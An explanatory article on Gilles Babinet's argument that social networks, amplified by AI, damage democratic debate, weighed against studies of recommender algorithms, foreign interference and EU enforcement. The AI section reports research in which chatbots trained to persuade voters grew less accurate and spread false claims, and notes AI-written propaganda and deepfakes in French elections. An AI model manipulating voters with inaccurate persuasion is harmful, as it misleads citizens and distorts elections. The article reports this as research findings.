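# Gilles Babinet on social media, AI, disinformation and democracy

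## Who Gilles Babinet is and how he changed his mind about the internet

Gilles Babinet is a French entrepreneur and author who has spent much of the past fifteen years advising the French state on digital policy. He co-chaired the government's digital advisory council, the Conseil national du numérique (CNNum), from February 2021 until 2025. He has also been France's Digital Champion since 2012, representing the country in a group that works with the European Commission on digital policy. Babinet argues that social networks in their present form are incompatible with healthy democratic debate and that artificial intelligence makes the danger worse. His best-known formula is "la démocratie n'est pas soluble dans les réseaux sociaux en l'état" (democracy does not mix with social networks as they now stand). He used it before a parliamentary inquiry into TikTok on 2 June 2025 and repeated it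 two days later to the National Assembly's foreign affairs committee (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 69*, 2025).

For most of his career he believed something close to the opposite.

### Entrepreneur and adviser

Babinet left school at 15, passed the baccalauréat at 20 as an independent candidate and has founded nine companies since 1989, the first in industrial work at height. The best known is Musiwave, a mobile music business he launched in 2000. The American firm Openwave bought it for $139 million in 2006. Several later ventures served marketers. Captain Dash gave them dashboards for their data, and Digibonus ran polls, prize draws and photo contests for brands on social media. He had therefore worked in the online audience business well before he blamed it for the state of public debate.

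His public roles began in 2011, when he became the first president of CNNum. Under him the council worked on competitiveness, innovation funding, online education and open data, and treated digital technology mainly as an opportunity France might miss. He left in 2012 to become Digital Champion, returned as vice-president in 2018 and became co-chair with Françoise Mercadal-Delasalles in 2021. During those years he also wrote columns for the business daily *Les Echos* and for the Institut Montaigne, a Paris think tank. His books include *L'Ère numérique, un nouvel âge de l'humanité* (2014), on how the digital revolution would change schools, medicine and the state, and *GreenIA* (2024), on using AI to help the climate. He speaks as a practitioner, and the figures he gives parliamentary committees generally come from other people's research.

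### What CNNum was and what became of it

CNNum was created by decree in April 2011, under President Nicolas Sarkozy, as an independent advisory commission attached to the government member in charge of digital affairs. According to the Conseil national du numérique's press release *Le CNNum lance un appel au débat sur notre civilisation numérique* (2022), it had twenty members that year, sixteen named by the prime minister and four from parliament, all serving two-year terms. The council could publish opinions, organise public consultations and, when the government asked, comment on draft laws, but it could not make rules or fine platforms.

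Its record of independence was uneven. In December 2017 the president, Marie Ekeland, and 28 of the 29 other members resigned after the government sought the removal of a new appointee, Rokhaya Diallo. But in 2019 members openly opposed the Avia bill against online hate, proposed by a member of the governing party, and the Constitutional Council later struck down large parts of it. Leading CNNum gave Babinet access to ministers and a hearing in parliament, but his opinions were not necessarily French policy or the views of the council, which spoke collectively in its reports.

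The June 2025 hearings took place in Babinet's last days as co-chair. On 12 June, eight days after he spoke to the foreign affairs committee, the minister Clara Chappaz announced a new council at the VivaTech trade fair. ActuIA's *The National Council for AI and Digital Technology Takes Over from CNNum* reported that Anne Bouverot, the special envoy for France's AI summit, and Guillaume Poupard, a former head of the national cybersecurity agency, took over from Babinet and Mercadal-Delasalles. Babinet's new task was to extend Café IA, CNNum's programme of local public discussions about AI, nationwide.

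Legally, the change was closer to a renaming than a replacement. A decree of 4 September 2025 amended the 2017 decree governing CNNum, and the institution became the Conseil de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique (CIANum). It remains advisory. According to the French AI and Digital Council's *The AI and Digital Council*, the government may consult it on any draft law or regulation in its field, and its members serve unpaid for two years, renewable once. Babinet is not on CIANum's list of seventeen members. The council still covers his subject, but with a different emphasis. The first of the three aims in its *Note d'intention* for 2025–2027 concerns the economy, jobs and technological sovereignty. The second includes the attention economy and access to reliable information, but gives priority to protecting children online.

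Babinet has continued to speak in public. In June 2026 an events listing, outgoing.world's *Conférence de Gilles Babinet*, advertised a free talk in Enghien-les-Bains on whether AI will make human sensitivity obsolete or lead to a new humanism. The listing still described him as Digital Champion and a professor at the business school HEC, though an events site is weak evidence of who holds an official post.

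### The terms of his argument

A *recommender algorithm* is the software that selects and orders the posts a user sees. No one can read everything posted on a large network, so the company that runs it writes the rule for choosing what to show.

The *attention economy* is the business model behind that choice. Platforms earn advertising money by keeping users watching, so they have a financial reason to set their algorithms to favour whatever holds people longest, whether or not it informs them. Vincent Champain, who chairs the think tank Observatoire du long terme and testified beside Babinet on 4 June 2025, told the committee that on social networks expression is free while attention goes to the highest bidder. Babinet had described the same mechanism in a 2018 interview, Institut Montaigne's *Facebook and the Challenges of Online Information*. He said that Facebook's model relied largely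 on addiction, which the company called "commitment", and on virality, which gives more visibility to content that plays on feelings, including hatred.

Two European laws of 2022 set the legal framework for online platforms. The *Digital Services Act* (DSA) requires platforms to let users report illegal content and to be open about how they moderate content and target advertising. The largest must also identify the risks their services create for society and assess their own measures against them. The European Commission supervises this work and can impose fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. The *Digital Markets Act* (DMA) limits how dominant platforms can favour their own services or keep competitors out. Babinet welcomed both laws in 2022 as a major advance because they place duties on companies in advance (*ex ante*), whereas older laws mostly punished harm after it had occurred.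 By 2025 he complained that Brussels hesitated to apply them.

### From utopia to dystopia

Babinet's early belief in the internet, which he later disowned, was widely shared. He told the Assembly's committee on culture and education on 7 December 2022 that in the 1990s "we" were all convinced that the internet would help to bring democracy and education to everyone, especially in emerging countries, and that economies would grow without inflation. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 15* (2022), he traced this mood to Francis Fukuyama, the American political scientist who saw the end of the Cold War as the final victory of liberal democracy. In 2025 he also cited the fall of the Berlin Wall and the American columnist Thomas Friedman, whom he summarized as saying that the internet was a force for good that necessarily led to democracy.

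*Civilisation numérique*, a short book that the Conseil national du numérique (CNNum) published in February 2022, explains more clearly why people expected this. Information would pass between citizens instead of coming down from institutions, and a very large number of people could take part, give their opinion and create. The council's members recalled hoping that this would support civic innovation and be the key to spreading democracy. They added that they had not been wrong to think so at first.

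Babinet has given different dates for the end of the illusion. In 2025 he placed it around events "at the turn of the 2010s". But in *Information Technology*, a column for the Institut Montaigne, Babinet (2020) had treated 2011, the year of an Arab Spring that many people credited to social networks, as a high point. He dated the break to 5 June 2013, when *The Guardian* published its first article based on documents from Edward Snowden, who revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA). In the 2022 hearing he said the optimistic story both culminated and stopped with the Snowden affair. The Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy had exploited the personal data of tens of millions of Facebook users, then deepened the disillusionment.

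Babinet had long believed that the internet would be a pillar of democracy. He opened his testimony on 4 June 2025 by admitting that this was "une erreur de jugement", an error of judgement. He had been publishing the substance of this admission for at least five years, and some of it for longer. In November 2015, *Les Echos* ran a column by him whose title called the Islamic State the monstrous child of the internet years.

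His view of where the threat came from did change over those years. In the 2018 interview, days after Mark Zuckerberg appeared before the European Parliament, he treated Facebook mainly as a problem of health and competition. He compared the probable effects of social media to those of tobacco, welcomed a ban on mobile phones in secondary schools and wanted a compulsory technical gateway through which start-ups could use Facebook's data. He opposed breaking the company up because he thought it would be very aggressive towards the United States. He mentioned false news last, as a worry "insofar as it may affect the healthy functioning of democracy". In the 2020 column he mainly blamed states. He wrote about the NSA, China's social rating and internment of Uighurs, and the Pentagon's $10 billion contract with Microsoft. He gave Cambridge Analytica a single sentence, as proof of how fragile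 democracies are. He made the platforms and their advertising model his central concern only in the testimony of 2022 and 2025.

The Snowden revelations and the Cambridge Analytica scandal explain why Babinet stopped trusting the companies and states behind the internet, but his claim about public debate needs separate evidence. Snowden exposed government spying, which doesn't rule out the view that social networks improve democratic debate. Cambridge Analytica is more relevant because it involved politics and Facebook, but that scandal was about who obtained personal data and for what purpose. It did not show how a recommender algorithm affects an ordinary user's feed. Babinet looks for evidence about public debate in research on how platforms amplify hostile posts.

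### Two statements of 2022

*Civilisation numérique* is a collective work by the Conseil national du numérique, though it is often associated with the council's two co-chairs, and it is more tentative about democracy than Babinet is on his own. The council wrote that algorithms and the data economy of the dominant networks could endanger the production of reasonable consensus. It said that the questions of whether the networks put democracies at risk or feed populism had clearly arisen, but it left them open. The members also doubted that the internet had simply fallen from utopia into dystopia, and thought the two phases were probably two slopes of the same wave. In their view, the early internet's hostility to regulation had left a space without common rules, and while some people celebrated the power of citizens, others were preparing to profit.

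They took their model for what should follow from the legal scholar Alain Supiot. Before artificial light, darkness limited the working day. Lamps removed that limit, and employers drove people beyond their strength. Conflict followed, and labour law eventually prohibited what darkness had once made impossible. On this view, the digital revolution still lacks its equivalent of labour law. For democracy, the Conseil national du numérique (2022) kept much of the original hope and proposed a "democracy of contribution", in which citizens help to build public services with digital tools, the state continues to open its data, and digital commons such as Wikipedia and OpenStreetMap receive support.

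Babinet made his own statement in a column for *Les Echos* about a week before the December hearing. He told the deputies that the column was about the shift from a utopian to a dystopian vision of digital technology. Platforms that had presented themselves as servants of the common good, he explained, had turned out to have private interests that were sometimes sharply opposed to it. He said this had caused a break in people's relation to truth and knowledge, which he even called a new epistemology, and that experts had lost their standing.

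The other witness, Asma Mhalla, who teaches the politics of technology at Sciences Po, told the same committee that social networks had become anti-democratic by nature, because of their business model, the biases of their algorithms and their hold on the mind. Babinet accepted much of her description but not her conclusion. He did not think that economic liberalism must corrupt democracy. He cited Adam Smith and Alexis de Tocqueville, whom he wrongly called founding fathers of American democracy, as writers who had warned against unchecked economic power and wanted strong regulators. He also thought that authoritarian regimes usually lose by controlling information. His example was China, where he said that talk against the need for vaccination had cut industrial output by 40 per cent, though he gave no source for the figure. He said that it was pointless to shut oneself up in a dystopian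 logic, and that the crowd that spreads false news also had to help regulate it.

### What he did not give up

Babinet kept that reserve in 2025, although his tone had hardened and he now argued that AI intensifies the risks. Immediately after admitting his error, he told the deputies that he remained convinced of the benefits of social networks, above all as an alternative channel of information at a time when media ownership is concentrated. The words "en l'état" in his statement express this half of his position. He complained that trolls had taken the statement out of context after the TikTok hearing, and that thousands of hostile comments then presented him as an opponent of democracy.

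Babinet argues for keeping social networks partly because he has a low opinion of the alternatives. In 2022 he told the committee that news channels and social networks echo each other, and that many channels depend on advertising, as the platforms do, so the amount of traffic matters more than the quality of what anyone says. He cited Japan as an exception because its press has solid funding of its own. If television has the same problem as the networks, sending people back to it would fix little. But a handful of companies own the networks too, so it is doubtful that they offer a way around concentrated ownership. Ségolène Amiot, a deputy for the left-wing party La France insoumise, made that point in the same 2022 session, a few weeks after Elon Musk took over Twitter. She said that a few billionaires' control of the media, digital or otherwise, undermined the right to pluralist information.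 Babinet's answer is to keep the networks but change how they work, through laws that preserve them as places where information circulates and stop them from deepening divisions.

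## How platforms and AI distort public debate, in his view and in the evidence

Babinet's case against social networks "en l'état" (as they stand) begins with the advertising-funded attention economy, in which recommender algorithms favour whatever holds people's attention. In his view, sweeping remarks do that better than careful arguments. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Commission d'enquête sur les effets psychologiques de TikTok sur les mineurs* (2025), he told deputies on 2 June that nuanced speech does not meet the platforms' criterion of "stickiness". He feared that only radical speech would eventually find a place, and that it would contaminate politics as a whole.

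Marie-Laure Denis, who heads the French data protection authority, had explained to the same inquiry that morning how TikTok selects videos. The company records how long people watch and what they share or like. It combines this with their account and purchase data, and can then infer what they respond to and even their emotional state. When someone shows interest in a new subject, videos about it soon displace the earlier ones.

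In Babinet's account, television then picks up what social networks have made popular. Asma Mhalla added at the 2022 hearing that broadcasters now plan programmes around segments meant to go viral online.

His colleagues at the CNNum shared much of this diagnosis but mostly used it to argue for remedies. Jean Cattan, the council's secretary general, called TikTok a leader in tools for making money from attention. Alombert (2024) argued in a note for the council, *Assurer nos libertés à l'ère de l'intelligence artificielle*, that if the platforms' features and business models cause disinformation, the state should change those before trying to control what citizens do.

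Babinet also argues that screens take time away from places where people must talk to others they did not choose, such as the village café, the church, the public square, military service and public services. He takes this argument from Robert Putnam, the Harvard political scientist who wrote *Bowling Alone* (2000). By Babinet's figures, daily screen time in the United States rose from two hours to almost four between 1980 and 1988. It has now reached seven and a quarter hours there and about five hours and 40 minutes in France.

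This supports a complaint about screens better than one about recommender algorithms, because the first rise he cites dates from when the screen was a television. In *Bowling Alone*, Putnam himself roughly estimated that electronic entertainment explained about a quarter of America's civic decline and generational change about half. French conscription ended because Jacques Chirac decided in 1996 to make the army professional.

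### The figure of six to eight times

On 4 June 2025, Babinet told the Assemblée nationale's foreign affairs committee that Stanford studies from some years earlier had found that social networks amplify hateful remarks six to eight times more than articulate ones. He thinks this largely explains why debate has polarised. In December 2022 he had given the Assemblée a slightly different version, saying that polemical content brought six times more "natural traffic" than complex content that showed critical thinking.

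He named no author, title or year on either occasion, and no well-known Stanford study reports such a ratio. The "six" may come from *The spread of true and false news online* (2018), in which Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral followed about 126,000 stories that some three million people shared on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. This source is only a guess, and the finding would not support Babinet's claim anyway. The three researchers worked at MIT and studied true and false news rather than hate. They also attributed the gap mainly to people's own choices about what to retweet.

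Researchers who have measured the effect of the ranking itself have found it to be much smaller. Smitha Milli and colleagues' *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025) compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm chose for about 800 users, recruited in February 2023, with those the same users would have seen in chronological order. Among political posts, 62 per cent of the algorithm's choices expressed anger, against 52 per cent in the chronological feed, and 46 per cent expressed hostility towards the other political side, against 38 per cent. Both shares are about a fifth higher under the algorithm, which fits the direction Babinet describes but is far below six to eight times. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm picked, which supports his view that platforms optimise for something other than what people want.

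French researchers have reached similar conclusions. The mathematician David Chavalarias argues in his book *Toxic Data* that X (formerly Twitter) and Facebook are dangerous for democracy (reviewed by Schuh in *Les réseaux sociaux, incompatibles avec la démocratie ?*). In an earlier audit, Chavalarias and two colleagues collected volunteers' feeds through a browser extension and found that Twitter over-represented emotional and toxic posts from the accounts the volunteers followed.

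As an example, Babinet also told the committee about the hostile comments he received after trolls isolated his "soluble" remark to the TikTok inquiry. The remark does not appear in the written record of the inquiry hearing, where he calls the networks in their current form "pas compatibles" with healthy democratic functioning. The Assembly broadcast the session live, so the trolls presumably worked from the video.

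He concluded from this that people deliberately take remarks out of context, as also happens on television, and that algorithms then amplify the quarrel. The episode is a fair example of the first point. To establish the second, he would need data that only the platforms have, showing how many people saw the comments because a platform ranked them highly and how many because others passed them on.

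### What changing the feed does to people

Angrier feeds do not necessarily make voters angrier. They made no measurable difference in the first large experiments, which Meta let outside academics run on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) gave a random share of about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. Those people spent less time on the platforms, as Babinet's account would predict. On Facebook they saw less uncivil content, but more content from untrustworthy sources. Their polarisation did not measurably change.

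In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed some users about a third less content from sources that shared their politics, and found no effect on attitudes either. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues objected in 2024 that Meta had temporarily changed its algorithm around the election to limit untrustworthy news, so the Guess team may not have tested the ordinary feed.

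Later researchers targeted hostile posts directly and did find an effect. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) had 1,256 X users install a browser extension for ten days during the 2024 American campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension moved them down the feed for some users and up for others, without X's involvement. People who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt colder by a similar amount. The team compared this to about three years of change in American polarisation. This is the best experimental support for Babinet's argument. Several of the researchers were at Stanford, but they published almost six months after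 he testified. Ten days is also too short to show whether the effect would build up or fade.

Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) ran a longer trial, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023 they randomly assigned almost 5,000 American users to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. People who moved to the algorithmic feed used X more and became more conservative on some questions, including the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. People who moved the other way showed no comparable shift. The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm leads users to follow conservative activists, whom they keep following after it is switched off. Hostility between the parties did not change significantly in either direction.

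The lack of any effect on hostility counts against Babinet's claim about polarisation. The shift in opinions, however, is relevant to a complaint he made about his own account. He told the foreign affairs committee that Twitter showed him only far-right political content, although he does not identify with the far right, and that it was impossible to find out why. Michel Guiniot, a deputy for the Rassemblement national, objected that he had come to hear speakers with a minimum of objectivity, and that by using the words "far right" Babinet was throwing millions of voters to the dogs. He said Babinet should stand for election if he wanted to share his political opinions.

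Babinet was describing posts and said nothing about voters. But one man's feed is weak evidence, and the experiment on X is stronger evidence. Gauthier and his colleagues found that the algorithm promoted conservative content and demoted posts from traditional media, at least for Americans in 2023.

*Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter* (Ferenc Huszár and colleagues, 2022), an older study co-written by several Twitter employees, found that personalised timelines favoured the mainstream right over the mainstream left in six of seven countries, including France. It found no evidence that the algorithm favoured extreme parties over moderate ones, which would have to be true for Babinet's fear about radical speech to be right. The data predate Elon Musk's purchase of the company, so X may work differently now.

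### Whether the fault lies in the networks themselves

Mhalla argued in 2022 that social networks had become antidemocratic by nature. If she was right, changing their algorithms would not be enough. She reasoned that American thinking treats democracy as a market of ideas, whose competition produces public debate. This works only if the competition is free. Recommendation systems and the pursuit of attention make some content far more visible than the rest, so in her view the networks violate the principle meant to justify them.

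Babinet agreed that the change was a break with the past, but he denied that technology had a consciousness of its own that made it stronger than democratic institutions. His position and Mhalla's are closer than they sound, because a law or a company could in principle change the business model and algorithms that Mhalla blamed.

The Piccardi experiment supports Babinet on this point. The team changed only the order of posts, not the networks or their users, and feelings towards the other party changed. A simulation by Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg (2025), *Can We Fix Social Media?*, gives some support to Mhalla's conclusion, though for a different reason. Their simple network of AI-generated users had no recommender algorithm, but partisan clusters still formed. A small elite got most of the attention, and extreme voices got extra reach. A chronological feed spread attention more evenly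 but amplified extreme voices further. Artificial users are a poor substitute for people, but the result suggests that following and reposting may cause some of the damage that Babinet attributes to ranking.

Other French writers disagree about whether social networks cause the crisis. Emmanuel Dupont, replying to an article by Grunberg and Missika, argued that the networks only reveal a crisis whose real cause is that democracies have become unable to decide. In *Délibération et décision. Réponse à Emmanuel Dupont* (2026), Grunberg and Missika maintain that the transformation of the media is destroying democratic deliberation. The Académie des technologies' *La lutte contre les informations toxiques à l’ère numérique* (2026) is closer to Babinet and holds that networks, recommender algorithms and some uses of AI amplify toxic information, which then polarises society.

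Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro (2017), in *Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization among US demographic groups*, found that polarisation had grown most among the groups least likely to be online, such as the elderly. This makes it harder to blame social networks alone. Babinet could answer that television carries the networks' quarrels to people who never log in, but it would then be very hard to tell whether television or the networks started them.

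### Foreign interference and the "Gerasimov doctrine"

Babinet argues that hostile states exploit a weakness that the advertising model created. He told the foreign affairs committee that the "Gerasimov doctrine", named after the chief of Russia's general staff, had set out from the 2000s how digital tools could destabilise a country cheaply. For the price of a fighter jet, he said, one could mount massive and extremely effective operations. People ran the first operations by hand, but automated systems and bots now form a second generation of disinformation tools, which he warned could overwhelm France.

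In 2022, Babinet gave the example of Russian gas. He said Russia had combined ordinary lobbying with social media posts presenting gas as central to decarbonisation, and that this had helped persuade Europe to buy Russian gas in bulk. He did not offer a way to separate the effect of the posts from the effects of lobbying and price.

The "Gerasimov doctrine" does not exist. Mark Galeotti, a British specialist on Russia, coined the phrase in 2014 as a catchy title for a blog post about an article Valery Gerasimov had published the year before. In 2018 Galeotti apologised in *Foreign Policy*, under the headline *I'm Sorry for Creating the 'Gerasimov Doctrine'*. He explained that Gerasimov had been describing how he thought Western governments brought down regimes, as in the Arab Spring, not laying out a Russian plan. Babinet's date is also about a decade too early.

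Frédéric Petit, a centrist deputy, repeated that dating at the hearing, but his interpretation was closer to Galeotti's. He said Russian leaders believed that disinformation had given their adversaries a decisive advantage in the Cold War, and thought they were using the same tactic in response.

Foreign operations are still real. Michel Herbillon, a conservative deputy, reminded the committee that Romania had annulled its presidential election in December 2024 after a campaign involving several thousand automated accounts. He added that France had formally attributed the 2017 hacking of Emmanuel Macron's campaign to Russian military intelligence.

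There is less evidence that such operations are "extremely effective". In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter in the 2016 US election and its relationship to attitudes and voting behavior* (2023), Gregory Eady and colleagues matched the feeds of about 1,500 Americans with their survey answers. One per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure, and the researchers found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes or votes.

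Vincent Champain described a similar concentration during the Covid crisis, when 4 per cent of the population received 80 per cent of the disinformation. He thought campaigns mainly have influence where they can build on existing instability. If so, they could have little effect on average and still sway a divided country or a very close election.

### AI, from overestimated risk to greatest upheaval

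In December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Babinet told deputies that AI was a massive source of productivity and that France tended to overestimate its risks. In June 2025 he called it the greatest upheaval our civilisation had ever faced, for good and for ill, and said we were not at all prepared. The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because the first answered a question about AI in public administration, and in the second he still expected unprecedented productivity, even if the technology stopped advancing. But by 2025 he was also worried about its effects on information, social relations and even private life.

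Babinet argues that AI already runs the recommender algorithms that choose what people see, and can now also write the posts and operate the accounts. He also predicted new kinds of social network powered by AI, with TikTok as a possible forerunner. Meta and OpenAI both launched feeds of AI-generated video within four months of his prediction.

His fellow witness Laurent Guimier, a journalist, went further and spoke of an "atomic moment" that had put a means of destroying democracy in everyone's hands. The deputy Laetitia Saint-Paul, who was preparing a report on AI and interference, agreed that AI had changed the nature of the problem. But she noted that many experts she had interviewed saw greater scale, better quality and lower costs but did not conclude that the paradigm had changed.

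One documented case fits Babinet's "second generation" well. In *Generative propaganda*, Morgan Wack and colleagues (2025) studied a propaganda site with ties to Russia before and after it adopted generative AI. With AI, the site's operators published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found them as persuasive as the earlier articles. The researchers did not measure effects on elections.

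The strongest results on persuasion come from conversations with chatbots. For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had almost 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, while tailoring the message to the individual added little. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

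In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots that argued for a candidate before real elections. In the United States, a chatbot for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters about ten points. These are large effects for political persuasion, and today's models are more capable than those tested. But the participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot instructed to persuade them, which few voters do during a campaign.

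This danger also differs from the one that worries Babinet, automated accounts flooding a feed built to reward outrage. These chatbots persuaded individuals mostly by giving them arguments and factual claims, some of them false. Helberger, de Vreese and colleagues (2026) connect the two dangers in *IA générative et démocratie*, a study for the Council of Europe. They argue that generative AI can amplify the spread of synthetic disinformation on existing social networks, and that many of the companies developing it also run those networks or have ties to them. They also expect benefits, such as translation and more accessible political information.

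At the June 2025 hearing, the Socialist deputy Alain David asked Babinet about strict rules for algorithms in election periods. Babinet suggested heavier fines, civic education and a larger budget for Viginum, the state service that detects foreign digital interference. He did not discuss French elections specifically during the hearing.

The research brief *L’IA dans les élections municipales 2026* treats the March 2026 vote as the first French local election in which campaigns used generative AI on a massive scale. Candidates made posters with it and set up chatbots to explain their programmes. The brief also confirms abuses, including defamatory deepfakes and astroturfing, in which a few people pose as a popular movement.

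Voters also used AI during those elections, about 16 per cent of them according to a study by the think tank Terra Nova cited in franceinfo's *Des partis aux électeurs, l’IA redessine déjà la campagne présidentielle de 2027* (2026). In *« IA, dis-moi pour qui voter »*, Badouard (2026) sees such uses as reviving an old debate about whether the tools people use for information shape their opinions.

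In *Présidentielle 2027*, Mendès France (2026) asked eleven AI models 5,005 times who would be the best candidate for France in the 2027 presidential election. Half the answers named someone. Six models gave a name in more than 80% of their answers, while the other five, including Claude and Gemini, refused or evaded the question. His wording demanded a name, so the figures probably overstate how often an ordinary user would get a recommendation. The answers did not all favour the same candidate, so any influence could partly cancel out, unless most voters consult the same model.

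## Making platforms accountable

Changing how social networks work requires a way to make their owners comply, and Babinet would start with money.

### Fines that hurt

In December 2022 Babinet told the Assemblée nationale's culture committee that when regulators fine an American technology giant, its share price rises the same day. He repeated this in June 2025, explaining that investors are reassured by how small the fine is. He argued that companies will respect the rules only when a fine costs them several months of revenue, not a few days or hours. He also wants courts to increase the fine when a company appeals and loses, so that hiring good lawyers to drag out a case no longer pays.

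Platforms' share prices sometimes rise on news of a fine, but not always. Facebook's shares rose by almost 2 per cent in July 2019 on news that American regulators had approved a $5 billion settlement. Alphabet's fell by about 2.5 per cent the day the European Commission fined Google €2.4 billion in 2017. Facebook's penalty was about a month's revenue, far more than the few days' revenue Babinet complains of, but its shares still rose because investors had been expecting the penalty. Share-price movements mostly show whether a fine surprised investors. Whether a fine deters depends on how much the company earned from the offence and how likely it was to get caught.

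In 2022 Babinet also said, wrongly, that the DSA's greatest weakness was a cut in the maximum fine, from 10 to 6 per cent of turnover, at the end of France's presidency of the EU Council. The Commission's original proposal of December 2020 already set the ceiling at 6 per cent. He was probably thinking of the DMA, which the Commission proposed on the same day with a ceiling of 10 per cent. The fines he wants, of three months' revenue, would require a ceiling of 25 per cent, above even the 20 per cent that the DMA allows for repeat offences.

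EU judges can already increase a DSA fine on appeal, as well as reduce or cancel it. Increasing it every time a company lost would penalise the company for using a legal right, and Babinet did not explain how he would avoid that.

Heavy fines are also risky when they punish a platform for individual posts. The Avia law of 2020 would have given platforms 24 hours to remove clearly illegal hate speech, but the Constitutional Council rejected this requirement, partly because it would have encouraged them to delete lawful posts too. Babinet told the deputies that he and CNNum had always had constitutional reservations about the law, and that the DSA had put the debate back in order. These reservations are compatible with his call for severe fines if the fines target how a company designs and runs its service, which is mostly what the DSA regulates.

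### Whether Brussels has been afraid to act

By 2025 Babinet was complaining that nobody was using the existing powers. He told the Assemblée nationale's foreign affairs committee that the Commission "a le marteau qui tremble" (its hammer is trembling). He blamed the confrontation with the United States, whose vice-president, J. D. Vance, kept accusing Europe of censorship.

The Commission had not yet fined anyone under the DSA when he said this, though in 2024 it had made binding TikTok's promise to withdraw a scheme that rewarded Europeans for watching videos. In December 2025 it issued its first fine, charging X €120 million for its paid blue check marks, its poor advertising archive and its obstruction of researchers. Later that month the United States imposed visa bans on Thierry Breton, the former commissioner behind the DSA, and on four campaigners against online hate and disinformation.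 So American pressure was real, but it did not stop the Commission from fining an American network.

The Commission imposed larger fines on online shops in 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *AliExpress fine* that AliExpress was fined €550 million in July for failing to stop sales of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products, the largest DSA penalty up to then. Its parent company, Alibaba, takes in that much in less than two days. According to Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026), the Commission also fined Temu €200 million and in October backed the company's plan to fix the problems. Both shops are Chinese-owned, so neither case tests Babinet's claim about fear of Washington.

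The cases closest to his concerns have moved more slowly. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the DSA, citing infinite scroll, autoplay and the recommender algorithm. The European Commission (2026) listed another preliminary finding against TikTok in its November news. The Commission has also preliminarily found Meta in breach over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*). A preliminary finding is a formal accusation that the company can still answer, and it carries no fine.

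Some cases end in a settlement. EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026) described one on 30 November, in which Meta promised users of its two networks easier ways to complain. Marie-Laure Denis of the French data protection authority would probably see that as progress. She told the TikTok inquiry that orders to comply matter even more than fines, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 20* (2025).

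### Letting users choose the algorithm

Babinet thinks the DSA also lacks an essential provision for interchangeable algorithms. He wants a new part of the DSA to make platforms let users replace the platform's recommender algorithm with one of their own choice, so that they can escape any bias the platform has built into its own.

He came to this point after complaining about the far-right posts in his Twitter feed. He said that when anyone asked for an explanation, the company merely pointed to the algorithm it had open-sourced "four years ago", which was obsolete and buried under later layers of moderation and control. Twitter actually published the code on 31 March 2023, just over two years before he spoke. Jean Cattan of CNNum called the release interesting but very partial, and traced it to a 2022 meeting between Elon Musk and the French government.

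X updated the code in September 2025 and in January 2026 published a new version built on the technology behind its chatbot, Grok. The new code showed that the system predicts what a user will do with each post and adds up the predictions, but X initially released it without the numbers for how much each action counts. In the 2023 version, which included those numbers, a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like. Even with such numbers, Babinet could not have explained his own feed without the trained model and the data X held on him.

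An invented example shows what a choice of algorithm would change. Léa follows four accounts in her town, and a model has estimated how likely she is to like or reply to each account's latest post. Rule A ranks the posts using Twitter's 2023 weights for these two actions, 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply, and ignores everything else in the real formula. Rule B ranks them only by how likely she is to like them.

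| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score under rule A | Place under A | Place under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A councillor insults cyclists | 2% | 8% | 1.090 | 1st | 4th |
| A friend's holiday photo | 40% | 3% | 0.605 | 2nd | 1st |
| An engineer's accident figures | 20% | 2% | 0.370 | 3rd | 2nd |
| A newspaper's budget summary | 10% | 1% | 0.185 | 4th | 3rd |

The insult comes first under rule A because Léa might answer it angrily, and last under rule B because she is unlikely to enjoy it, but nobody has deleted anything. On Bluesky, a network similar to Twitter, anyone can run a rule like this on their own server. The server sends the app an ordered list of posts to display, and Léa can switch rules by changing tabs.

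Babinet also cited Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, but it is a less fitting example because its main feed is chronological and users mostly choose between servers and apps.

The DSA provides some accountability. Article 27 requires platforms to explain in plain language the main criteria behind their recommendations and, where they offer several options, to make switching easy. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling the user, such as a chronological feed. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ruled against Meta because Facebook and Instagram kept returning users to the profiled feed after they had chosen the non-profiled one.

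Neither article requires a platform to publish its code, explain why a particular post appeared or accept an outsider's algorithm. Léa could insist on a chronological feed, but not on rule B, which needs predictions about her. Babinet is therefore right that the DSA does not provide for interchangeability.

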